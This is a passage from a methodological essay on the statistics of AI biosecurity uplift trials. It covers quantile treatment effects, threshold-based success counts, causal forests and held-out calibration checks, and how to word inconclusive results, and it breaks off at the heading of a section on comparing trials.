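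The agency's preferred check is a third arm, which here would be a small group that gets help from an experienced biologist instead of an AI. If that group did no better than the internet arm, the trial probably couldn't have detected useful help from AI either.

### Who should have to prove what

Medicine usually puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a treatment works. Altman and Bland accept this for new treatments but question it for public health, where waiting for proof can mean failing to prevent harm. Their 1995 examples include two warnings that looked uncertain at the time, that cattle disease could spread to people and that chemicals in cot mattresses caused infant deaths. In 1996, the British government acknowledged a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human brain disease. The mattress theory turned out to lack good evidence.

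The argument for precaution with AI is that missing a real uplift could do far more harm than a false alarm. Trials may also underestimate the danger. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), points out that trials measure both what a model can do and how well participants use it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image. Outside developers can also take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Righetti adds that there are other explanations for the gap between the trial and AI's test scores, and that the result should still lower most experts' estimates of the risk.

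One response is to loosen the significance threshold. In the invented trial of 100 people, raising it from 5% to 20% increases the power to detect the 15-point interaction from 47% to 72%, but it also quadruples the false positive rate. If a team tests five independent modifiers and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from 23% to 67%. If a fifth of the interactions researchers test are real and about this large, the share of significant results that are real falls from 70% to 47%. False alarms also do harm. They can lead to AI systems that refuse legitimate questions from scientists, and people who hear many false alarms may ignore a true one.

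I think a looser threshold is reasonable for choosing what to study next, but not for announcing that AI helps one group more. A reassuring claim should have its own test, with the burden of proof on whoever makes it. The European guideline's rules for drug safety are a useful model, since they aim to show that a drug does not increase a risk by more than an acceptable margin. Under such a rule, a developer who says that uplift is negligible has to show that the upper bound on uplift is below the margin. If a non-significant result were enough, a developer could pass most easily by running a tiny trial.

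A drawback of this rule is that small trials will almost never meet a strict margin, so every model would remain under suspicion. Regulators therefore need other evidence as well, such as whether the AI can do the task alone. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary. Safeguards take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals. An inconclusive trial would then be a reason to keep precautions in place and collect more data, even though it had not found a danger.

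### Wording the result

An inconclusive result should be reported with its confidence interval and a description of who took part. A suitable wording for the laboratory trial's result on biology experience would be: "The trial did not establish whether novices with more biology experience gain more or less from AI. The odds ratio for AI changed by a factor of 0.68 for each additional standard deviation of experience (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.36). No experienced biologists took part, so this result does not apply to them."

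A report of a supported null result should also state the equivalence margin. The trial in the first row of the equivalence table would need about 700 participants, and the team could write: "Novices and experts gained similar amounts from AI. The difference in gains was 2 points out of 100 (90% confidence interval −3 to 7), within the 10-point margin we registered before the trial."

If none of 50 novices with AI completed a task, the claim should state an upper limit on the gain: "No novice with AI completed the task. With 95% confidence, we can rule out that AI raises the success rate of people like these by more than 6 percentage points under the conditions of this trial, but we cannot rule out a smaller gain."

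## Measuring effects on the most capable participants

AI assistance could change results for the few people who come closest to success even when a trial finds little or no average uplift, and for misuse those people may matter most. "The most capable participants" can mean people who were skilled before the trial or people who finish near the top of it. AI can change who finishes near the top, so the two groups may differ, and they need different analyses.

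The right way to measure the effect on people who were already skilled is to test the interaction between AI access and earlier performance. In the Alibaba study, Ni and colleagues grouped customer-service agents by earlier performance and found that access significantly shortened whole chats only in the lowest fifth (by 5.7%) and the middle fifth (by 2.3%). That alone doesn't show that the other fifths gained less.

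Nobody knows in advance who will finish near the top, so a sound analysis compares the distributions of final scores in the two arms, usually through quantile treatment effects or the share of people who pass a threshold. Measuring how much the ten best finishers in the AI arm have improved since the pretest would be misleading, because regression to the mean would make them seem to have improved even if AI did nothing.

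### The quantile treatment effect

Suppose each arm has 50 people, and researchers rank each arm's scores from lowest to highest. The 90th percentile is the 45th score. If that score is 70 in the internet arm and 78 in the AI arm, the quantile treatment effect at the 90th percentile is 8 points.

More formally, let F(y) be the share of an arm that scores y or less. The inverse function Q(q) is the lowest score at which that share reaches q. The quantile effect at rank q is then

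Δ(q) = Q_AI(q) − Q_internet(q).

On a graph of F for both arms, this is the horizontal distance between the two curves at height q.

Quantile effects can reveal differences that an average hides. In *What Mean Impacts Miss*, Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2006) analysed about 4,800 women in Connecticut, whom the state had randomly assigned to its old welfare rules or a new programme. The new programme let women keep more of their earnings but limited how long they could claim welfare. Once the time limit took effect, average income was only $14 a quarter higher under the new programme, but the quantile effects ranged from −$300 in the lower half of the income distribution to +$300 in the upper half.

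An ordinary subgroup analysis would have missed this variation. When Bitler and colleagues compared women who had dropped out of high school with the rest, the average effects were almost the same in both groups, and the quantile effects varied about as much within each group as overall.

### Why it is not the effect on the person at that rank

Suppose four people would score 2, 4, 6 and 8 without AI, and the AI arm's scores are 4, 6, 8 and 10. The quantile effect is 2 points at every rank. The last three columns of the table show different ways AI could have produced those scores.

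| Score without AI | With AI, if everyone gains 2 | With AI, if only the weakest gains | With AI, if the strongest two lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Each of these columns contains the scores 4, 6, 8 and 10, so they would look identical in a trial that records only final scores. The top score rises from 8 to 10 in every column, but in the third this is because the weakest person went from 2 to 10, while the strongest gained nothing from AI. It would be wrong in that case to report that "AI added 2 points for top performers".

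The claim would be right under rank invariance, the assumption that each person would have the same rank with AI as without it. The person at the 90th percentile without AI would then also be at the 90th percentile with it, so the quantile effect at that percentile would be that person's gain.

Rank invariance is a strong assumption even when a treatment does nothing. Dong and Shen (2018), in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*, ask readers to imagine a class of students and their clones taking the same test. Luck alone would give many students a different rank from their clone's. Rank similarity, a weaker assumption, allows for such luck and requires only that each person has the same chances of ending up at each rank with AI as without it. Under this assumption, a person's expected gain is the average of the quantile effects over the ranks they might reach.

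Even rank similarity is doubtful for AI assistance. People differ in how well they use a chatbot, and that skill may have little to do with how well they work alone. If half the participants paste in the AI's answer and the other half ignore it, the final ranking depends largely on who pasted it.

### Testing whether people keep their rank

No trial observes the same person both with and without AI, so researchers can't directly check whether AI changes people's ranks. Instead, they can compare the pretest scores of the top finishers in each arm to see whether the same kinds of people occupy the top ranks. In the four-person example, the AI arm's top finisher would have a high pretest score if everyone gained 2 points and a low one if only the weakest person gained.

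Studies of training and education have found that ranks change. Dong and Shen tested data from a large US job-training programme and strongly rejected rank similarity for both men and women. Men's ranks shifted throughout the earnings distribution, while women's shifted mainly near the bottom. To check the test, they ran it with age as the outcome, which training cannot affect, and found no sign of a change. Frandsen and Lefgren (2018), in *Testing Rank Similarity*, found systematic changes in rank in a Tennessee experiment on class sizes.

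A small uplift trial would be unlikely to detect such changes. With 50 people per arm, the top tenth of each arm is five people. The two groups' average pretest scores would have to differ by well over one and a half standard deviations for the comparison to have 80% power. Testing whether the pretest predicts final rank equally well in both arms uses everyone's data and is more sensitive. But passing either test doesn't establish rank similarity, because ranks may have changed for reasons that the pretest doesn't measure.

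### What the data allow without that assumption

Researchers can drop the assumption and calculate the full range of individual gains that would fit the two sets of scores. Fan and Park (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference*, show how to estimate these limits from a randomised experiment. The share of people who gain nothing or lose is

- at least the largest value of F_AI(y) − F_internet(y) at any score y, or zero if that is negative
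- at most 1 plus the smallest value of F_AI(y) − F_internet(y), or 1 if that smallest value is positive.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points in each arm, and the average is 50 in the internet arm and 60 in the AI arm. The share of people who don't benefit from AI could be as low as zero, because everyone may have gained 10 points. The upper limit depends on the score at which the arms differ most in the share of people at or below it. That score is 55, and 40% of the AI arm and 60% of the internet arm score 55 or less, so the upper limit is 1 + 0.40 − 0.60, or 80%. In that extreme case, AI makes no difference to 80% of people and adds about 51 points, on average, for the other 20%. The median gain could be anywhere from −17 to 37 points.

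These limits are wide even though the example ignores sampling error. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) likewise found, in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, that such limits revealed little about how a social programme's effects were distributed. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) got plausible results for job training in an earlier paper, *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, but only by assuming that people who would earn more without the training would also earn more with it.

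According to Fan and Park, background data generally tighten the limits, but often not by much. In the bell-curve example, if a pretest correlated at 0.7 with the final score in both arms, and AI added the same average amount at every pretest level, the upper limit would fall from 80% to about 73%. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* is part of a newer line of work that uses the random assignment itself to test claims about individual gains, such as what proportion of people benefit.

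The limits are much narrower when few people succeed at the task. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and 17% with it, then between 12% and 17% of novices succeed with AI but would have failed without it. If the rates are 40% and 72%, as they were for the experts in the earlier example, the range is 32% to 60%.

Even if everyone keeps their rank, the quantile effect at the 90th percentile is the gain of a person with a high score, who may not have a large gain. If AI helps weaker people more, the highest scorers gain the least. Fan and Park show that quantile effects match the quantiles of individual gains only if ranks stay the same and the effects also rise with rank.

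For estimating danger, it often doesn't matter which people improved. If AI assistance raises the 90th percentile from 70 to 78 points, a tenth of people like the participants can now reach about 78, whether or not they are the same people who would have scored highest without it. Sampling error aside, a positive effect at any percentile also proves that some people gained. Who gained matters more for decisions about particular people, such as whether to restrict a model to trained biologists. Those decisions need evidence of an interaction, meaning that the effect of assistance varies with a characteristic someone can check beforehand.

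### How noisy the top of the distribution is

The standard error of a percentile in one arm of n people is approximately

√(q(1 − q)/n) / f,

where f is the density of scores at that percentile, meaning how tightly people's scores are packed there. Near the top, scores are further apart, so replacing a few people can move the percentile a long way.

In an arm of 50 people, the standard error of the 90th percentile is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 0.042, divided by the density of outcomes at that percentile. If outcomes follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that density is 0.175/σ, so the standard error is 0.24σ. The quantile effect is the difference between the two arms' 90th percentiles, so with 50 people in each arm its standard error is √2 times as large, or 0.34σ.

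| Comparison, with 50 people per arm | Standard error | Effect detectable with 80% power | Total people needed to match the precision of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20σ | 0.56σ | 100 |
| Median | 0.25σ | 0.70σ | about 160 |
| 90th percentile | 0.34σ | 0.96σ | about 290 |
| 95th percentile | 0.42σ | 1.18σ | about 450 |

If σ is 20 points, this trial could reliably detect an average gain of 11 points, but a gain at the 90th percentile would have to be at least 19 points. The formula is an approximation for large samples. Only two or three people in each arm score above the 95th percentile, so even the standard error is unreliable there.

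Bitler and colleagues had far more data, over 33,000 quarterly records for the first period of their study, but still left the 98th and 99th percentiles out of their graphs because the estimates varied too much. In that period, earnings under the new programme were lower at every percentile from the 88th to the 97th, but only the effect at the 92nd was individually significant.

A claim that AI helps the top *more* than the middle also requires comparing the two effects, as does a claim about novices and experts. With 50 people per arm, the difference between the effect at the 90th percentile and the effect at the median has a standard error of about 0.35σ, so the true difference would have to be almost 1σ for the trial to have 80% power to detect it.

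Averaging the quantile effects over a range of ranks makes the result depend less on any single score. *Rectified Linear Unit Regression* (2026) does this for each tenth of the distribution in a study of how a lottery offer affected doctor visits. The confidence interval was still widest in the top tenth. In the trial of 100 people, the average effect over the top fifth of ranks would have a standard error of about 0.31σ, slightly smaller than at the 90th percentile alone.

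Coarse scoring scales cause a different problem. If graders give whole marks from 1 to 10, a percentile can only move in whole marks, and one participant can shift it from 7 to 8. Counting how many people reach a given mark is usually clearer.

### Counting people who pass a threshold

A quantile effect is the difference in score between the two arms at a given rank. A closely related measure is the difference between the arms in the share of people who pass a threshold score. On the graph of the two arms, this difference in shares is the vertical distance between the curves.

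Thresholds are useful when partial success has little value. Suppose 25 experts all score 5 out of 10 without AI. If AI raises five of them to 9 and does nothing for the rest, the average gain is 0.8 points and 20% of the group now score at least 8. If AI instead raises everyone from 5 to 5.8, the average gain is the same but nobody reaches 8.

Risk models often need a direct estimate of the share of people who can complete a task. For example, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would follow if AI caused a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

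In its trial of experts and students, OpenAI counted how many people in each arm scored at least 8 for accuracy on each task. Under its grading rules, only a 10 meant a fully successful answer, and someone who missed an early step earned nothing for later ones. OpenAI chose 8 as its main cutoff because it judged that scores close to 10 were also a concern.

More people reached the threshold with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was significant. On the formulation task, Marcus reads OpenAI's table as showing that one of 25 experts reached the threshold without GPT-4 and four of 25 did with it. He notes one possible interpretation, that experts were four times as likely to succeed with GPT-4.

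OpenAI used Barnard's exact test because a bell-curve approximation can be inaccurate with counts this small. The test assumes that both arms have the same true success rate and calculates the chance of a gap at least as extreme as the one observed. It repeats this for every possible success rate and reports the highest chance as the p-value. For one success against four, the p-value is about 0.12 when testing only for a benefit from AI, and about 0.23 when testing for a difference in either direction. The observed gap is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 31. A trial would need about 95 experts per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 16%.

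The fourfold ratio is also probably exaggerated, because Marcus singled out one task after seeing the results for all of them. OpenAI's other analysis avoids this problem by comparing the arms on how many of the five tasks each person completed at or above the threshold. Experts with GPT-4 did better at thresholds of 7 and 8. OpenAI calls these effects "moderately large", but they were not significant either. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except coming up with ideas, so the higher thresholds revealed little.

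Marcus objects that thresholds are arbitrary and discard information. If AI raises everyone's score equally, a threshold that a tenth of people pass does use only about a third of the information in the scores, so the trial needs almost three times as many people. OpenAI's choice of 8 was also a judgement, though it reported the results for 7, 9 and 10 too. The best protection is to register one threshold with a reason for it, such as the lowest score at which a protocol would work, and to publish the counts at the others. Picking the threshold that gives the smallest p-value would inflate false positives, just as searching for the best cut point on a pretest does.

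### An AI study that looks beyond the average

*Verified, not generated* (2026) found gains concentrated in the bottom fifth of marks in a university course. It was not a randomised trial. The researchers compared the half of the course that had AI study materials, checked by experts, with the half that did not, and looked at how the marks in each half changed. With 85 students in each cell, the number of marks below 30 out of 50 fell from 20 to 9 in the half with the materials and rose from 6 to 16 in the other half. The estimated effect is

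(9 − 20)/85 − (16 − 6)/85 = −24.7 percentage points.

Almost half of this estimate comes from marks worsening in the half without the materials, so it is correct only if marks in the other half would have worsened just as much without AI. At the boundary for first-class marks, the estimated effect was only −2.4 points (p = 0.828). The researchers warn that their estimates for the extremes depend on small counts, so this is not good evidence that the materials did nothing for the best students.

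The students studied from AI materials rather than using an AI system to help with a task, so the results are a poor guide to whether the best performers in an uplift trial would gain.

### The best result in each arm

Some readers will care most about the single best performance. Marcus argues that it would be very serious if even one malicious expert got far enough to create a deadly pathogen. The best result with AI shows what is possible for someone like the participants, but the difference between the best results in the two arms is a very poor measure of uplift.

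One reason is that a larger group tends to have a better best performer. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| People in the arm | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If a trial had 100 people with AI and 25 without, the best score in the AI arm would average about 0.54 standard deviations higher than the best score in the other arm, even if AI did nothing. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the gap would be about 11 points. Dropouts can cause a smaller version of the same problem in a trial that began with equal arms.

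Arms of equal size remove this bias, but the estimate is still noisy. With 50 people per arm, the difference between the two best scores has a standard error of about 0.66σ, more than three times that of the difference in means. Recruiting more people hardly helps, since with 1,000 per arm the standard error is still about 0.50σ, while that of the difference in means falls to 0.04σ.

The best performer's arm is almost no evidence of whether AI helped. If AI makes no difference and the arms are the same size, the best performer will be in the AI arm half of the time. Even the top five of 100 participants would all be in the AI arm 2.8% of the time by chance, and would all be in the same arm, whether AI or internet, 5.6% of the time.

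To compare best scores fairly between an arm of 100 people and an arm of 25, a team can draw many random sets of 25 people from the larger arm, record the best score in each set, and average those scores. It can then compare that average with the best score in the smaller arm.

Predicting the best performance outside the trial is harder still. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of a million people would be expected to score almost five standard deviations above the mean, but no small trial can check whether the curve holds that far out. Statisticians can extrapolate from moderately high percentiles to extreme ones, but the simulations of one such method in *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) used 5,000 observations. A trial with 50 people per arm would have to extrapolate from about five scores in each.

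## Searching for responsive participants with machine learning

To test an interaction, a team has to choose a characteristic in advance, such as pretest skill. A team that has recorded a dozen characteristics may prefer to search for the combination that identifies the people AI helps most. Machine-learning methods can run that search, and there are good ways to check whether the result is real. In a trial of 150 people, though, these checks can confirm only very large differences.

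### The conditional average effect

These methods estimate the conditional average effect, which is the average effect among people who share given baseline characteristics. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, write it as

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Here X is the list of characteristics, Y(1) is the score someone would get with AI, Y(0) is the score the same person would get without it, and E means the average. In the invented trial of novices and experts, τ is 25 points for novices and 10 for experts. Each value is an average, so two novices with identical measured characteristics may gain different amounts.

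With one yes-or-no characteristic, a team can estimate τ by comparing the arms within each group. Five such characteristics make 32 combinations, and a trial of 150 people has fewer than five people in each on average, so any usable method has to pool people who differ in some ways. A regression with several AI × characteristic terms does this by assuming that each characteristic changes the effect separately and linearly. With machine-learning methods, the data determine whom to pool.

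### How a causal forest works

A causal forest is a large collection of decision trees that sort people by how much the treatment seems to help them. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, developed the trees, and Wager and Athey combined them into a forest. With typical settings and 150 participants, the steps are:

1. Draw 75 participants at random and divide them into a splitting set and an estimating set of 37 or 38 people each.
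2. In the splitting set, try dividing people at every value of every characteristic, for example into those below and above 40 on the pretest. Keep the division that makes the effects of AI on the two sides differ most.
3. Divide each side again in the same way, and stop when the groups would become too small. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
4. Place the people in the estimating set into the leaves according to their characteristics. In each leaf, subtract the average score without AI from the average score with it.
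5. Repeat all this with thousands of new random draws. Each participant's estimated effect is the average over the leaves that match their characteristics.

If a participant's leaves in three trees have effects of 22, 9 and 14 points, the estimate from those trees is 15.

Athey and Imbens call a tree "honest" if it uses some participants' data to choose the groups and other participants' data to estimate the effect in each group. Suppose AI adds 10 points for everyone, but three participants over 50 happen to do very well with it. The tree will tend to separate older people from the rest because the difference in effect looks large. Estimating the effect from the same participants would then overstate it for older people. Other participants over 50 are not especially likely to have been lucky, so an estimate from their data would be 10 points on average, which is correct.

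Honesty leaves each tree with fewer people for estimating effects. If a tree has four leaves, each contains about nine people from the estimating set, and the estimated effect in a leaf has a standard error of about 0.65σ, or 13 points if scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 20. Averaging over thousands of trees makes the estimates smoother, but every tree draws on the same 150 people.

Wager and Athey proved that, under certain conditions, a forest's estimates converge to the true effects as the sample grows, and they showed how to calculate confidence intervals. The proof does not establish how well those intervals work in a small trial. Athey and Imbens suggest that single honest trees suit clinical trials with a few hundred patients. They argue that the confidence intervals remain valid, but valid intervals can still be too wide to be useful. Their own simulations used at least 1,000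 people.

Others doubt that honesty is worth using in small samples. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that it requires large samples, and cites simulations, designed to resemble a randomised trial, in which forests performed better without it. A team that drops honesty within the trees has even more reason to test the predictions on people whose data were not used to train the forest.

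### Meta-learners, Bayesian trees and "uplift modelling"

Meta-learners are recipes for turning any ordinary prediction method into an estimator of effects. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, describe four common ones:

- A T-learner fits one model to the AI arm and another to the control arm, then subtracts their predictions.
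- An S-learner fits a single model that includes AI access as one of its inputs, then compares its predictions with access switched on and off.
- An X-learner starts with two models, uses them to fill in the score each person would have had in the other arm, and then models the resulting gains.
- A DR-learner combines predicted scores with each person's chance of receiving the treatment, which in a randomised trial is already known.

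The T-learner is the easiest to understand but risky in small trials. It fits separate models to the treatment and control groups, so in an evenly split trial of 150 people, each model learns from only 75. Noise in the two models' predictions can then look like differences in how much participants gain.

Bayesian additive regression trees add up many small trees, with a prior that shrinks each tree's contribution. The method produces a range of plausible effects for each person. A variant, the Bayesian causal forest, applies separate shrinkage to the variation in the treatment effect.

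*Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) compared several methods in simulated trials that randomised whole groups of people. In one scenario, only the Bayesian tree methods had 95% intervals that consistently contained the true effect about 95% of the time. Intervals from causal forests contained it less often than that, as did those from the Bayesian methods in some settings.

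Marketers call this kind of estimation "uplift modelling" and use it to predict which customers will buy something only if they see an advertisement. The term has nothing to do with misuse, and an uplift trial that reports only the average effect of AI involves no uplift modelling.

### Checking whether the variation is real

A causal forest gives different people different estimated effects even when AI helps everyone equally, so a histogram of those estimates is not evidence that the true effects vary. *Behavioral case study #1*, a teaching example about reminders to apply for student aid, makes this point about its own forest, whose estimates vary widely. To show that effects vary, the predictions have to work on people whose results were not used to fit the forest.

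Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, offer checks that work with any algorithm, however inaccurate. A researcher trains the algorithm on some participants, predicts the gains of the others, and runs a calibration regression on the others' actual scores. With equal arms, its simplest form is

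score = a + b × (AI − ½) + β × (AI − ½) × (predicted gain − average predicted gain).

The coefficient b is the average effect, and β estimates the true difference in effect for each point of predicted difference. If the algorithm predicts that one person will gain 20 points more than another and β is 0.4, the best estimate of the true difference is 8 points. A β of 1 means that predicted differences are the right size on average. If everyone gains the same amount, or if the predictions are unrelated to the true effects, β is zero. A β significantly above zero is therefore evidence both that effects vary and that the algorithm can partly predict how.

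The second check sorts the held-out people into groups by predicted gain and compares the arms within each group. If the predictions are any good, the top group should gain more than the bottom one. Chernozhukov and colleagues then compare the characteristics of these two groups to describe who seems to gain most and least.

Sorting people by effects estimated from their own results would be badly misleading. Suppose a team divides 150 people into five arbitrary groups, estimates the effect of AI in each, and subtracts the smallest estimate from the largest. If σ is 20 points and AI helps everyone equally, the difference will still average about 17 points.

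Chance also affects who ends up in the held-out part. Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that researchers may, even unintentionally, look for a split that supports what they already believe. They recommend splitting the data many times, taking the median p-value and doubling it. Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, prefer cross-fitting. The researcher divides the sample into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, predicts for the fifth, and repeats this for each part, so that everyone receives a prediction from a model trained without their result.

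Imai and Li compared the two approaches in simulations with 100, 500 and 2,500 people. The 95% intervals from repeated division contained the true effect nearly 100% of the time at every sample size, so they were wider than necessary. The cross-fitting intervals were also too wide, but less so, and took about a fortieth of the computing time. Either method should therefore protect a small trial against false positives, though it would also miss more real differences.

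A third check needs no fixed groups. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, rank people by predicted gain and calculate, for each fraction u,

TOC(u) = average gain among the top fraction u − average gain overall.

If the top fifth gains 25 points and the average gain is 15, TOC(0.2) is 10. The rank-weighted average effect summarises the TOC curve over all fractions and is zero if the ranking is useless. One version, AUTOC, heavily weights the few people at the top of the ranking. Another, the Qini coefficient from marketing, treats the top and bottom symmetrically. The Qini coefficient is probably the steadier choice in a small trial, unless the team expects AI to help only a few people. Both can also test a ranking made without machine learning, such as one by pretest score.

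### What 150 people can confirm

Suppose a team uses cross-fitting to predict how much each of 150 participants gains from AI assistance, then sorts them by predicted gain into five groups of 30, with 15 people per arm in each group. If σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each arm, the estimated effect in one group has a standard error of √(σ²/15 + σ²/15), or 0.37σ. The difference in effect between the top and bottom groups has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.52σ. For 80% power, the true difference must be 2.8 times that, or about 1.4σ. If σ is 20 points, the top fifth has to gain about 29 points more than the bottom fifth.

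A team that tests its predictions on only part of the sample needs an even larger gap:

| People with held-out predictions | People per arm in each fifth | Standard error, top minus bottom | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150, by cross-fitting | 15 | 0.52σ | 1.4σ |
| 75, a single half | 7.5 | 0.73σ | 2.0σ |
| 50, a single third | 5 | 0.89σ | 2.5σ |

The algorithm also has to sort people into the right groups. If true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a perfect ranking would produce a 28-point gap between the average effects in the top and bottom fifths. An algorithm trained on about 120 people will not rank perfectly. If its predictions correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, the gap shrinks to 14 points and the power falls to about 27%.

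The calibration regression is somewhat more sensitive because it uses the whole prediction instead of cutting it into groups. Under a perfect ranking, it has 80% power when true effects have a standard deviation of about 9 points. If the correlation between predicted and true effects is 0.5, the standard deviation would need to be about 18 points, which is roughly that of the scores.

Differences in AI's effect between groups are no easier to detect when the outcome is success or failure. At the success rates of the laboratory trial's cell task (55% without AI and 69% with it), a trial with five groups of about 30 people could reliably detect a gap between the top and bottom groups only if it were at least about 70 percentage points. If every group started at 55%, no group's success rate could rise by more than 45 points, so a gap that large would require AI to lower the bottom group's rate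 by about 25 points.

### How the methods have performed

The real example closest in size to an uplift trial comes from nutrition. In *Causal Forests in Practice*, Aktary, Lalani and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a Canadian trial that gave low-income adults coupons for farmers' markets. They had usable data on 263 people and gave the causal forest 12 baseline characteristics, including age, income and body mass index. The outcome was a diet score from 0 to 100.

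None of the checks found variation. The calibration slope was 0.44 (p = 0.27). In the held-out data, people with high predicted gains gained 2.25 points less from the coupons than people with low predicted gains (95% interval −13.5 to 9.0). AUTOC was also slightly negative. The forest still ranked body mass index as the most important variable, but an ordinary interaction test for it was not significant. Aktary and colleagues caution that forests tend to favour variables with many possible values, so a high rank is weak evidence that a characteristic matters.

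They then simulated trials in which the coupons' effect differed by 5 points between people with more and less education. With 263 people, the forest detected this difference 40% of the time, and reaching 80% power required about 1,050 people. The earlier formula for a single planned comparison between two equal groups gives almost the same number, (11.2 × 14.5 ÷ 5)² ≈ 1,055, if scores vary as much as they did at baseline. Machine learning removed the need to guess the right characteristic but still required a large sample.

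A simpler approach is often better in trials with fewer than a few thousand people. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of regression in simulated trials with six characteristics. One let the treatment effect vary with every characteristic. The other combined the characteristics into a single prediction of how each patient would do without treatment and let the effect vary only with that prediction, as Kent and colleagues recommend for smaller trials.

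With 500 people, the single-modifier regression estimated effects more accurately in most scenarios and tied in the rest. With 2,000, it was still usually more accurate. With 5,000, the flexible regression was more accurate in about half of the scenarios and the single-modifier regression in about a quarter. Philipona and colleagues did not test causal forests, but a forest is more flexible than either regression, so it would probably need at least as much data as the flexible regression to outperform the single-modifier one.

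In an uplift trial, the single modifier would be predicted performance without AI, and a good pretest measures most of that directly. But this approach misses any characteristic that changes the gain from AI without affecting unaided performance. Philipona and colleagues consider such characteristics very rare in medicine, though they may be less rare in uplift trials. For example, skill at getting good answers from a chatbot should not affect unaided performance, yet Anand and Idan found that it predicted who gained. A team with 150 participants could therefore reasonably test only two modifiers, pretest score and skill with AI.

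Larger trials give mixed results. Davis and Heller (2017), in *Using Causal Forests to Predict Treatment Heterogeneity*, applied a causal forest to two randomised trials of a summer jobs programme for several thousand young people. They tested whether participants with larger predicted effects responded more in a held-out sample. They concluded that the forest could find differences in response for some outcomes that standard interaction tests would have missed. Yadlowsky and colleagues found robust differences in a large marketing trial, but no significant ones in two trials of blood-pressure treatment with thousands of patients each.

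The most discouraging evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who ran 17 methods on two trials of aspirin after a stroke, each with about 20,000 patients. In the training data, the methods seemed to separate patients whom aspirin helped from those it harmed. None did so reliably in held-out patients from the same trial or in patients from the other trial.

Aspirin's effect may barely vary with the characteristics those trials recorded, which would explain why the methods didn't find useful groups. The convincing patterns they found in the training data would still be a problem, because a researcher who skipped the held-out test could easily have published them.

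### Whether a small trial should use them

The main argument for using machine learning is that researchers will search for subgroups anyway. Chernozhukov and colleagues reviewed 189 randomised trials from leading economics journals and found that 76 reported at least one subgroup analysis. Researchers whose uplift trial has a disappointing average effect will be tempted to try many. A causal forest with a held-out check replaces that search with one procedure and one p-value. It can also find a combination of modifiers that nobody thought of, which a plan limited to one or two modifiers would miss.

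The argument against such a search is that it will almost always find nothing in a trial this small, and readers may take a null result from a sophisticated method as proof that AI helps everyone equally. In *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022), Imai and Li themselves warn that these algorithms may fail to find real differences when characteristics are many and samples small. The methods also require new choices, such as the algorithm, the number of trees and how to divide the data. Trying ten versions and reporting the best is still multiple testing, but it is harder for readers to detect.

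For most small uplift trials, the planned interaction test should come first, and a forest is worth adding only if the team will publish the result whatever it is. Running one takes little work once the data exist. But a team shouldn't shorten a good pretest to fit in a longer questionnaire, because more characteristics give the algorithm more noise to search through.

If a team does run such a search, it should register the characteristics, algorithm, settings, method of dividing the data and random seed before anyone sees the results. It should also name one main check, preferably the calibration slope. It can then report the slope, the effects in two or three sorted groups, and a simulation of what the trial could have detected. Three groups of 50 are easier to read than five of 30 and lose almost no power.

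If σ is 20 points, a typical result might be reported as: "In an exploratory analysis, a causal forest did not reliably identify participants who gained more from AI. The third of participants with the largest predicted gains gained 6 points more from AI than the third with the smallest (95% confidence interval −10 to 22). We had 80% power only to detect differences of about 22 points or more, so smaller differences may exist."

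The team should not present individual predicted gains as facts about participants, or list the forest's most important variables as effect modifiers. A significant calibration slope supports only the claim that the measured characteristics together predict some of the variation in gains. The top group may have lower pretest scores, be younger and use chatbots more, and 150 people are too few to tell which of these matters. The team can pick the most plausible one and register it as the sole modifier in a new trial. Because of the winner's curse, it should not base that trial's size on the gap it has just found.

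## Comparing and pooling separate trials of novices and experts

Readers often compare trials of AI assistance in novices with trials in people with doctorates to judge who gains more. Combining several small trials might help answer that question when one alone can't, but nearly all of these trials recruited one kind of participant, and they differ in much more than who took part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, says only that uplift may depend on users' expertise, and these limitations justify its caution.

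### The trials that readers compare

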